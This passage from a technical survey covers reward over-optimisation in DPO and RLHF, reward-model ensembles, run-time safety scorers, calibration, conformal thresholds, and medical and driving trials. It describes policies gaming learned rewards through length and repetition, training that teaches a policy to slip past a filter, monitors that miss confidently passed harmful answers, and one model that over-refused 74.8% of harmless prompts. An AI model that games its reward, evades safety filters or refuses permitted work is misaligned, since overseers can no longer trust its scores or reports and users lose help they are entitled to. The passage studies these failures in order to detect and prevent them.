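Reward over-optimisation begins with selection. An answer's score is its true quality plus an error, so choosing the highest-scoring answer favours large positive errors as well as high quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error makes up half of the winning answer's lead on average. True quality then still rises, but half as fast as the score. It falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from, and training can easily cause this.

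Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the effect of selection from $K$ answers. If $v$ measures the spread of the errors, and the reward model has no constant bias on the prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

on average. Raising $K$ from 8 to 128 increases this bound by about half. In iterative DPO, a developer who samples more answers per prompt therefore gets a clearer contrast between chosen and rejected answers, but also chosen answers with more inflated scores.

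Shi and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with the first extensive account of over-optimisation in RLHF, in 2023. Optimising a policy further against a learned reward kept raising that reward, while true performance levelled off or declined. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found similar patterns in DPO and related methods when the policy had drifted far from the reference model. Removing the explicit reward model does not remove the problem, because DPO can over-optimise its implicit reward.

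Shi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In their DPO runs, the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities kept growing after 1,000 steps, but the win probability sometimes declined. When it did, stopping earlier would have given a better policy. However, another reward model judged the outputs, so the experiments don't show when human ratings would have peaked.

Reading the policy's answers often reveals what it is exploiting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, mentions repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style. In medicine, a more likely problem is unwarranted confidence, which a non-specialist reading the samples might mistake for improvement.

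### Ensembles and shared errors

Averaging several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, because when one model scores an answer too highly, the others may not. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the closer a learned reward is to the true one, the more of the policy's improvement is real, and shows how averaging can bring the learned reward closer.

The benefit depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

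$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

(This $\rho$ is a correlation, not the log-ratio $\rho_\theta$.) With four independent models, the variance falls to a quarter. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

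Comparing the scores within an ensemble also can't reveal errors that all its reward models share. If four models give an answer a score of 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 and all four may overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models, which averaging already reduces. Finding shared errors requires outside evidence, such as a physician's review or a program that checks the answer's calculations.

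Afrin and Shihab also had five reward models choose among 32 answers that a very weak language model wrote for each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average. The ensemble's scores were much less inflated than those of single reward models, but it chose correct answers only about 3 percentage points more often.

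An ensemble can also fail when a policy trains against it for long enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgement of several models. Its accuracy on mathematics rose and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept climbing. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, which could make the failure look like steady progress.

How developers build the ensemble therefore matters more than how many models it contains. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an efficient design whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers. If the shared network fails to represent something, such as an unfamiliar drug interaction, every member lacks it. According to Afrin and Shihab, earlier work found that making the members differ before reward-model training helps more than doing so during training, but some errors still remain.

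*RewardUQ* (2026) uses uncertainty more directly by giving each answer an interval of plausible scores, $r_\phi \pm c\,u$, where $u$ might be the standard deviation across an ensemble and $c$ sets the width. If one answer scores 2.0 ± 0.4 and another 1.5 ± 0.3, the intervals overlap and the preference is uncertain. A hybrid pipeline could send such pairs to a specialist or leave them out of DPO. It could also rank answers by the bottom of their intervals, an idea related to pessimistic distillation.

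*RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and starting point mattered most to the quality of its predictions and intervals, and that starting from a model already tuned to score answers would have improved much of the earlier work. Evidence that uncertainty prevents over-optimisation in language models is weaker than some headline figures suggest. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents, but in simulated control and decision tasks rather than in language models.

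### What to log during training

No single curve reveals all of these failures. Developers should measure on held-out prompts and keep those about serious hazards separate, since mixing them with ordinary prompts could hide a change. They also need to sample new answers at each checkpoint, because the stored pairs alone would not have revealed the Portuguese model's failure.

KL divergence on the policy's own answers measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether the change is harmful. If the probability of a lethal answer rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and the other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is only about 0.04, compared with 0.65 for the safe policy in the earlier example with answers A, B and C.

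In a hybrid pipeline, developers can also measure how often the implicit and explicit rewards rank new pairs differently. A rise could mean that the policy is learning something other than what the reward model scores. This check is justified by analogy with ensembles, and no study seems to have validated it as a warning sign. *Less is More* found almost no correlation between explicit and implicit margins, so high disagreement may be normal. Low disagreement isn't reassuring, because a policy trained on the reward model's labels may have copied its errors.

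A held-out judge can detect over-optimisation if its score falls while the training reward rises. But judges can disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Judges can also fail to give a score. The judge used by Menezes and colleagues refused to grade two of six safety questions regardless of the answer, and its average score excluded them without any warning. Choosing a checkpoint by a judge's score also selects for that judge's errors, so developers need a different judge for the final evaluation.

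Refusals are informative only if developers log them for harmful and harmless prompts together. Zbib and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO in two runs labelled as using different data orders. One run refused 94.9% of harmful prompts and 29.5% of harmless ones, and the other refused 89.3% and 74.8%. The harmful prompts alone would have shown a gap of under 6 points between a cautious model and a nearly useless one. (The runs didn't control the actual order, so they show how fragile training can be and not which order is better.)

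Refusal rates also depend on the classifier used to count refusals. This study's main classifier agreed with human judgements on 88.7% of audited answers, but on only 77.5% of those in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Of 44 audited answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, people judged only 25 harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), DPO-trained models refused every harmful prompt in Hausa, but 94% to 95% of those refusals were of low quality.

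Averages over repeated attempts can hide unreliable refusals. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) tested DPO-trained models on disguised attacks against tool-using systems. The models' average refusal rates were 3.8 times their strict rates, which count an attack as refused only if the model refuses it on every attempt. By the strict measure, even the best model failed to refuse two thirds of the attacks.

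| What to log | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities, with the lowest token log-ratio | Both answers become less likely, or one token falls sharply | Where the lost probability goes, and whether the policy ever writes the chosen answer |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens | Entropy starts to fall, or the total shrinks | Fluent answers that are wrong |
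| KL divergence on the policy's own answers | A sudden rise, or steady growth without better answers | A small rise in the probability of a lethal answer |
| Disagreement between implicit and explicit rewards on new answers | A rise from its usual level | Errors that both rewards share |
| Held-out judge's score on new answers | It falls while the training reward rises | Errors the judge shares with the reward model, and prompts it declines to grade |
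| Refusals on harmful prompts, over repeated attempts | Fewer refusals, or refusals on only some attempts | Poor refusals, classifier errors and untested languages or attacks |
| Refusals on harmless prompts | More refusals | Vague or incorrect answers that are not refusals |

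## Scoring answers before they are released

A policy that shows none of these warning signs will still occasionally give a dangerous answer. Developers can add a run-time scorer, which rates each finished answer before a user sees it. The system can use the scores to choose the best of several answers, block answers below a threshold, or pass doubtful cases to a person. The explicit reward model that labelled the training data is poorly suited to this job, because training has already taught the policy to avoid most of the harmful answers that the reward model can recognise.

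### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but users receive a different mix of answers. The usual estimate of the KL divergence between that mix and the policy's own answers is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.86 for $n = 128$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is smaller if, for example, the policy often repeats the same answer.

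Selection also can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the policy, a limit that DPO doesn't have. When $n = 16$, an answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts reaches users at most once in 625.

Within that limit, the highest-scoring answer is still often one that the scorer has overrated, a problem similar to reward over-optimisation during training. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-$n$ depends almost entirely on the top of the score range. At $n = 64$, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. Scoring errors in that range can therefore spoil the results while hardly affecting the scorer's average accuracy.

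Whether more samples help depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the selected answers keep improving as $n$ grows. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the gains level off, but selection still beats picking at random. If they are much more common, as in a Student's t-distribution, the top score eventually depends almost entirely on error, and selection does no better than picking at random. It can do worse than random if the scorer makes its largest errors on bad answers, which is plausible for a reward model trained on few dangerous answers.

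Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using up to 32 answers per prompt. On the coding task, six of the models gave their highest scores to worse answers, in that the top-scoring eighth was correct less often than the average answer. This did not happen on the other four tasks. For three of those six models, accuracy on the coding task was highest with a single random answer and 8 to 17 percentage points lower with the top-scoring of 32 answers.

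The remedy was to use labelled answers to choose a maximum $n$. On the six bad combinations, this raised correctness by about 9 points over best-of-32. A version of the method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which favours high scores without always taking the highest, did about as well. Testing with 32 answers can't establish that sampling 64 would be safe.

Best-of-$n$ selection can replace some training, but the evidence for it is mixed. Deng and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ selection, using their small safety scorer, with offline DPO. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the two methods produced unsafe answers at about the same average rate (25.1% for selection and 25.7% for DPO). Selection did worse on Qwen2.5 (14.4% versus 10.8%) and much worse on the larger Llama 2 model (36.3% versus 25.7%).

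Selection also returns an answer even when every candidate is dangerous. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the number of unacceptable answers returned more than doubled as the number of candidates, $n$, rose from 1 to 32. The system therefore needs a minimum score for releasing an answer.

### Why a threshold needs calibration

A reward model trained on pairs can't support a threshold directly, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose it gives these scores:

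| | Good answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about insulin | 7 | 5 |
| Question about brakes | 2 | 0 |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 3 releases the dangerous answer about insulin and blocks the good one about brakes.

Better labels can supply the missing zero point, as the safe and unsafe marks do for a cost model. Rho and Lee let labellers reject every answer on offer, and trained the reward model to predict

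$$R(x,y) = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{choose } y)}{\Pr(\text{reject all})}$$

A score of 0 means that a labeller is as likely to choose the answer as to reject everything, so a safety-critical system would need a threshold well above that. In tests, the system generated answers in small batches and stopped when one passed. If none passed, it could hand the query to a person. The system released 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-$n$, but the only task tested was writing film reviews with the right sentiment.

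Developers can also calibrate an existing scorer. Specialists label a sample of answers as safe or harmful, and the developers fit a curve that turns a score $s$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(a s + b)$$

This procedure, called Platt scaling, does not improve the scorer's ranking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats learning a better score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate steps. A single curve also can't remove offsets that differ between prompts, like those in the table above. Separate curves for insulin and brakes would help but would require more labels.

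Published calibration figures often concern something other than the probability that an answer is safe. *WildReward* (2026) reports an average calibration error of only 2.76% after Platt scaling for predictions of which of two answers is better. This figure doesn't show how accurately the same reward model could estimate whether a single answer is safe.

With calibrated probabilities, the threshold follows from the costs of mistakes. The rule in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which goes back to Chow, is to answer only if the probability of being right exceeds

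$$p^* = \frac{R_{\text{withhold}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where each $R$ is the value of that outcome. If a safe answer is worth 1, a withheld one 0 and a harmful one −999, the threshold is 99.9%. Checking that answers near this threshold really are safe 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 labelled examples without a single harmful one.

The labelled cases also have to resemble the cases the system handles in service. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a setting of 0.75, the system did worse than if it had never answered. A similar problem arises if developers calibrate on single answers and then deploy best-of-16, because selection inflates the scores of the answers users receive.

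### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the average rate of harm. They do not require the score to be a calibrated probability. *CORA* (2026) applies one to agents that operate mobile phones. Each proposed action has a risk score, and the agent acts alone only if the score is at most $\tau$. Given $n$ labelled cases and a limit $\alpha$, the method takes the largest $\tau$ for which

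$$\frac{H(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $H(\tau)$ is the number of harmful cases in the sample that would get through. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, up to nine may do so. The expected rate of harmful actions is then at most 1%, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones. In practice, this means that they come from the same source under the same conditions.

A limit of 1% does not protect against rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the system can meet the limit by releasing every answer. To guarantee a rate of at most one in 100,000, the formula requires at least 99,999 labelled cases with no harmful answer released among them.

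A strict limit can also force the system to withhold many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if the model's error rate $\mu$ is above the limit, any such method must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of its answers when the worst possible loss is 1. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% at extracting names from text, so a 10% limit would require it to withhold at least 15.6%. A scorer that ranks answers poorly would have to withhold more.

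Kotte also applied thresholds from one data set to another on which the model's error rate was above the limit. The system exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer after every case did better because it certified none of the 16. Few deployed systems get this feedback, since nobody learns the right answer to most medical queries.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all queries. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with a finite sample. A system with an overall harm rate below 1% could still give harmful answers to 20% of questions about children's doses if those questions made up 2% of queries.

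*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of prompts. People rate several answers to each prompt in a sample. The method then finds the loosest threshold on a machine score that keeps this average below the limit, with a chosen level of confidence. If no answer passes the threshold, the system declines to respond.

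This guarantee holds even if the machine score disagrees badly with the human ratings, although the system will then decline more often. The main theorem holds only as the number of labelled prompts grows large, and it assumes that prompts are independent draws from one population. A hospital's queries may not meet that assumption, because they change with the season and with each new drug.

### A day of 100,000 queries

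Suppose a system answers 100,000 queries a day and 10 of its answers are harmful. The run-time scorer catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. On an average day, the results are:

| | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe answers | 1,000 | 98,990 |

One harmful answer gets through every two days, and fewer than one in 100 of the answers held back are harmful. If the system blocks all the answers it holds back, about 1,000 people a day get no answer to a question it had answered safely.

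If human reviewers spend three minutes on each answer the scorer holds back, the work takes about 50 hours a day. They see roughly 105 safe answers for every harmful one, which makes it hard to stay alert. If they mistakenly approve a fifth of the harmful answers, another 1.9 reach users each day, nearly four times as many as the scorer misses.

### Referring only the doubtful cases

A system can save reviewers' time by acting on its confident verdicts and referring only the rest for review. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested this with Jev, a commercial scorer that returns a probability $p$ of harm. They defined confidence as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and sent answers with confidence below 0.93 to a stronger judge model.

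On a test set with human labels, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) with high confidence, so they never reached the stronger judge. It never flagged a safe answer with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 reduced the misses to 1.9% but sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge. That share would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where most answers are harmless.

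A stronger judge did not find these misses when the researchers showed it some of them. In a later audit, people judged 10 confidently passed answers harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. These were borderline cases, and the two annotators never both called an answer harmful. Among the doubtful answers, GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. People can therefore find confident mistakes only if they also audit a sample of released answers.

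### Reusing the training reward model

The 95% catch rate in the example assumes that the scorer is given the same kinds of harmful answers as in its tests. This assumption fails if the scorer also labelled the policy's training pairs.

Suppose the policy gives 200 harmful answers a day before training, and the reward model catches 190 of them and overrates the other 10. Training on the reward model's labels stops the policy from giving the 190 but not the 10. The trained policy then gives 10 harmful answers a day, as in the example, but the same reward model catches none of them. If training instead removed 99% of the 190 and half of the 10, about seven would remain, and the reward model would catch 28% of them.

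Lee and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect when they trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Jev as the reward. Other models judged which answers were truly harmful. In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became less common. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But the harmful answers that Jev could catch usually fell faster, so the ones it missed made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained.

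Rounding the reward to 0 or 1 made misses more common, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. On medical and mental-health prompts, they rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points, although this change was not significant when measured with a second reference model. The policies still improved on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, so a developer who relied on that test would have accepted them.

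These runs used GRPO. Iterative DPO also turns scores into hard labels, but it does so by comparing two answers instead of applying a cut-off, so the same rise may not occur. The reference models also overcounted confident misses by a factor of seven to nine compared with human judgements.

Training against a filter can also raise its false-alarm rate. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that a policy trained to avoid being blocked tends to give answers just on the permitted side of the boundary, where small errors flip the verdict in either direction. Their remedy rewards answers whose probability of harm $t$ is far from the cut-off of 0.5:

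$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ is the score from a separate reward model for usefulness. With the filter running, this training reduced the harmfulness score, as judged by GPT-4.1, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.19 to 0.04 without making it less helpful. However, the reward is higher for clearly harmful answers than for borderline ones, on the assumption that the filter will stop the clearly harmful ones. This would make a filter outage more dangerous in a critical system.

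A separately trained scorer avoids some of the problem, but its errors may still overlap with those of the training reward model. Of 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, the open safety classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed 15 and 16, respectively. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three. In the example with 10 remaining harmful answers, a second scorer with this much overlap would release about five a day.

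### Reward models, safety classifiers and fixed rules

A general reward model is a natural choice for best-of-$n$ because it ranks answers by overall quality. Using it to block answers requires calibration, and it may judge safety poorly, as happened with the reward models that Lin and colleagues trained on ordinary chat data. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains one model for both ranking and blocking. That model did better than the others in the paper's comparison on two tests of whether a filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

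A dedicated safety classifier learns directly from safe and unsafe labels, so its output already has a zero point. Measured error rates vary widely. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares a small classifier with older machine-learning methods, *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) tests one for road traffic, and *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 classifiers. The last column below applies each false-alarm rate to 100,000 safe answers:

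| Classifier | Harmful cases missed | Safe cases flagged | Safe answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *COGNIT-Guard* | 1.5% | 0.4% | 420 |
| Older methods, same test | 3.5% | 5.9% | 5,900 |
| Road-traffic classifier | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2,700 |
| One of the more balanced classifiers in *TRACE*, on prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9,100 |

The test sets differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. *COGNIT-Guard*'s low false-alarm rate is based on one error in 238 safe cases, so the true rate could easily be 2%.

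False alarms can be much more common on specialist material. On a set of legal texts in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 63% of the safe items, Amazon's Bedrock filter 11% and Microsoft's Azure filter none. Azure's result is hard to interpret without its miss rate, because a filter that flags nothing also has no false alarms. In medical systems, general safety classifiers may also miss an incorrect dose in a polite answer, because most of them learn to recognise content such as violence, crime and abuse.

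The delay from scoring ranges from negligible to prohibitive. *COGNIT-Guard*'s classifier took about 22 milliseconds on average, and the road-traffic system completed all its checks within 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested filters on agents that carry out physical tasks, the slowest filter made the agent take 20 times as long. Best-of-16 requires generating 15 more answers, and a scorer that needs the finished answer prevents the system from showing text as the policy generates it.

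Fixed rules block an answer when it meets a condition written in advance, such as recommending more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day to an adult. They run almost instantly and always give the same result for the same answer, and a pharmacist can check each one. But they cover only the hazards their writers foresaw. There is little evidence on how well they work alone. The road-traffic system includes a rule filter, but its reported delay also includes a classifier and several judge models.

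Combining these methods catches more harmful answers but also flags more safe ones. Three independent checks that each flag 1% of safe answers will together hold back about 3% of them, or 3,000 a day in the earlier example.

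## Trials in medicine and driving

Researchers have built hybrid pipelines for X-ray reports, hospital discharge summaries and self-driving cars. DPO usually improved the results, but researchers often measured the improvement with the same score they had used to choose the training pairs. Clinicians confirmed a gain in a few small comparisons. The tests relied on stored data or simulators.

In medicine and driving, scores can come from sources other than people's choices between answers. Hospitals already keep a radiologist's report on each X-ray, and a simulator can calculate whether a planned path hits another car. A score computed from a rule can replace a trained reward model's score in the pipeline.

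Such scores also save experts' time, which is scarce. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* recruited evaluators from a mailing list of 13,000 Spanish physicians, but had them evaluate only its larger models because of the expert hours required.

### Chest X-ray reports

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models that write reports on chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the starting model wrote four reports, and an automatic metric compared each one with the radiologist's original. The highest-scoring report became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. This gave about 79,000 pairs for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters.

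They tried two metrics. GREEN uses a language model to grade radiology reports, and BERTScore is a general measure of similarity between texts. For a check on a different score, they used CheXbert, which extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, from both reports and measures how well they match. The larger model's results were:

| Training | GREEN | CheXbert average |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.249 | 47.9 |
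| DPO on pairs ranked by GREEN | 0.325 | 51.4 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by BERTScore | 0.285 | 53.7 |

Neither GREEN nor BERTScore was clearly the better metric for ranking the training pairs. Ranking by GREEN gave the larger gain in GREEN, but ranking by BERTScore gave the larger gain in CheXbert. Hein and colleagues suspect that the policy over-optimised GREEN. With the smaller but stronger model, the CheXbert average rose from 55.1 to 56.4 after training on the pairs ranked by GREEN and did not rise after training on those ranked by BERTScore.

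The policy also exploited GREEN's tolerance of length. When the researchers used GREEN to choose the training settings as well, the larger model's reports grew from 56 words to 140 on average, compared with 58 for the radiologists' reports. Most of the extra text was repetition. They therefore penalised any report longer than the radiologist's:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\ell/\ell_{\text{ref}},\,1)}$$

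Here $\ell$ is the length of the generated report and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the radiologist's, so a report twice as long as the radiologist's keeps half its score. Choosing the settings with this version of the score reduced the average report length to 69 words, although the training pairs still came from plain GREEN.

A radiologist reviewed reports on only three cases, which the researchers had picked as interesting. In one, the DPO-trained model reported fluid around both lungs that the starting model had missed. Three cases can't show how often DPO corrects such errors or introduces new ones.

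CheXbert is not a fully independent check either, because it relies on the same radiologists' reports as the training scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) argues that these reports systematically leave out some findings that are visible on the X-ray. If a radiologist doesn't mention an old rib fracture, a generated report that mentions it may score lower than one that omits it, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the omission. The paper proposes a loss that treats an unmentioned finding as unlabelled instead of absent.

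Better metrics may help. For *CRIMSON* (2026), three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases. The CRIMSON metric matched their preferences more closely than earlier metrics, and almost as closely as the radiologists matched one another. However, some candidates were randomly sampled reports or had findings added or removed, so many pairs may have been easier to rank than four reports that one model wrote for the same X-ray.

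Some of the gain from DPO may not depend on the scorer. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) used random pairs for DPO training. A radiologist compared reports on 100 cases and preferred the trained model's report in 33 and the original's in 7, with 60 ties. On another data set, three of five automatic scores fell for the same model. Hein and colleagues did not test random pairs, so their experiment doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

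### Discharge summaries and omissions

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that clinicians can see a gain, in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. They trained models to summarize notes on a hospital stay for the patient. The model wrote a draft, a detector marked statements that the notes did not support, and the model revised the draft until the detector found no more or the model reached a revision limit. They then trained the model with DPO, using the revised summary as the chosen answer and the first draft as the rejected one.

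The detector, MedCat, links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies. It therefore takes the place of a reward model in building the pairs, without new labels from clinicians. The main text does not give the number of pairs.

Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted the errors. Two of them marked each summary separately and then resolved their disagreements. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found:

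| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions of the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Supervised training on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision with MedCat at answer time | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on revised summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Supervised training nearly doubled the errors, even though it used summaries clinicians had written. Clinicians draw on more than the notes on the hospital stay when they write a summary, so a model that imitates them may learn to add details that aren't in the notes.

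DPO roughly halved the errors, but only unsupported statements decreased. Revision at answer time removed most of the contradictions, so the chosen summaries probably contained few, yet the trained policy still produced eight contradictions. The counts are too small to determine why. In smaller tests, where a single clinician counted the errors, they fell from 26 to 13 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 15 to 13 for a Gemma model.

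The clinicians counted false statements but not omissions, so a policy could lower its count by writing less. Their relevance ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which suggests that the summaries did not become empty. But a relevant summary can still omit important information, such as an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner.

Scoring summaries on omissions rather than additions can change which model looks better. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) had a language model compare summaries by two models, Med42 and Llama, for 200 hospital admissions. In 135 of them, the judge had a clear preference on both omissions and additions that the patient's records could confirm. In 102 of those cases (76%), it preferred one model on omissions and the other on additions. A scorer that looked only for additions would therefore often have picked the summary with the worse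 omissions. No clinician checked these preferences, but the conflict is frequent enough that it should concern developers.

One way to account for omissions is to grade completeness separately from accuracy. In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, an evaluator model grades each generated report on both. A report that falls below a strict threshold on either becomes a rejected answer, and the original report becomes the chosen one. High accuracy therefore can't make up for a missing finding, as it could if the evaluator averaged the two grades.

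### Clinical reasoning and treatment plans

DPO can also improve performance on clinical tasks without an explicit reward model. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared it with supervised training on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For medical exam questions, each of about 4,100 training examples paired the correct answer with a random wrong option. Physicians graded the models' free-text answers to 410 new questions. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% after supervised training and to 36% after DPO, and the Mistral model's rose from 22% to 33% and then 40%.

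The results on routing patients' messages were less consistent. DPO made both models better at deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The Llama model's F1 score for judging whether a message was urgent rose from 0.79 to 0.91 after DPO, while the Mistral model's fell from 0.87 to 0.85. The F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

The evaluation on summaries was circular because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results. A weaker Llama 2 model wrote the rejected summaries. The Llama policy's average grade rose from 4.21 to 4.34 out of 5 after DPO, possibly in part because it had learned to write like GPT-4. None of these experiments added an explicit reward model, so they provide a baseline for a hybrid pipeline but no evidence that one works.

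Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, tested an explicit score on treatment plans, but with GRPO instead of DPO. They used the records of 8,201 patients at a Chinese hospital to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model. After supervised training, they trained one copy with DPO and another with GRPO on a set of 1,678 samples that included rare and confusing cases. GRPO's reward compared each answer with the physicians' recorded decisions:

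$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{procedure}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

The first three parts check the type of infertility, the fertility procedure and the drug regimen. The dose part gives full credit for a starting dose within 25 units of the recorded one and half credit within 50. On 821 new cases, the results were:

| Training | Average accuracy on type, procedure and regimen | Initial diagnoses with at least one correct item |
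|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 76.0% | 41.3% |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 89.4% |

DPO hardly changed the average but made the initial diagnosis far worse. A second pass over the same pairs made it worse still, and accuracy on the fertility procedure fell from 75% to 12%. A developer who tracked only the average after the first pass would have had little warning.

Although GRPO had the best automatic scores, specialists preferred the supervised model. Two reproductive medicine specialists reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each response came from. They chose the supervised model's response as best 51% of the time, GRPO's 26% and the physician's recorded plan 23%. Liu and colleagues point out that the reward checked only the final decisions, while the specialists also read the reasoning. The review did not include the DPO model.

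The specialists' verdict is uncertain. Both co-wrote the study, and one preferred the supervised model to GRPO in 77.5% of direct comparisons, while the other did so in only 54%. Their ratings of whether a plan was feasible had almost no relation to whether its dose matched the recorded one. A different dose isn't necessarily wrong, but developers need to check doses separately because specialists reading a coherent plan may not notice an unsafe dose.

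The specialists flagged unsupported content in 15% of their reviews of the GRPO model's responses and 18.5% of their reviews of the supervised model's responses. They later classed the flagged content as potentially unsafe in 10 of these 67 cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither model is ready for clinical use.

### Driving paths ranked by safety rules

Driving gives developers scores that come from geometry and physics. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a policy that looks at a scene and picks one of 8,192 possible paths for the next four seconds. A simulator follows each path and computes

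$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. The other terms measure progress (EP), time to a possible collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a path that scores zero on either gets zero overall. This avoids the trade-off that lets a helpful but unsafe answer outscore a safe one.

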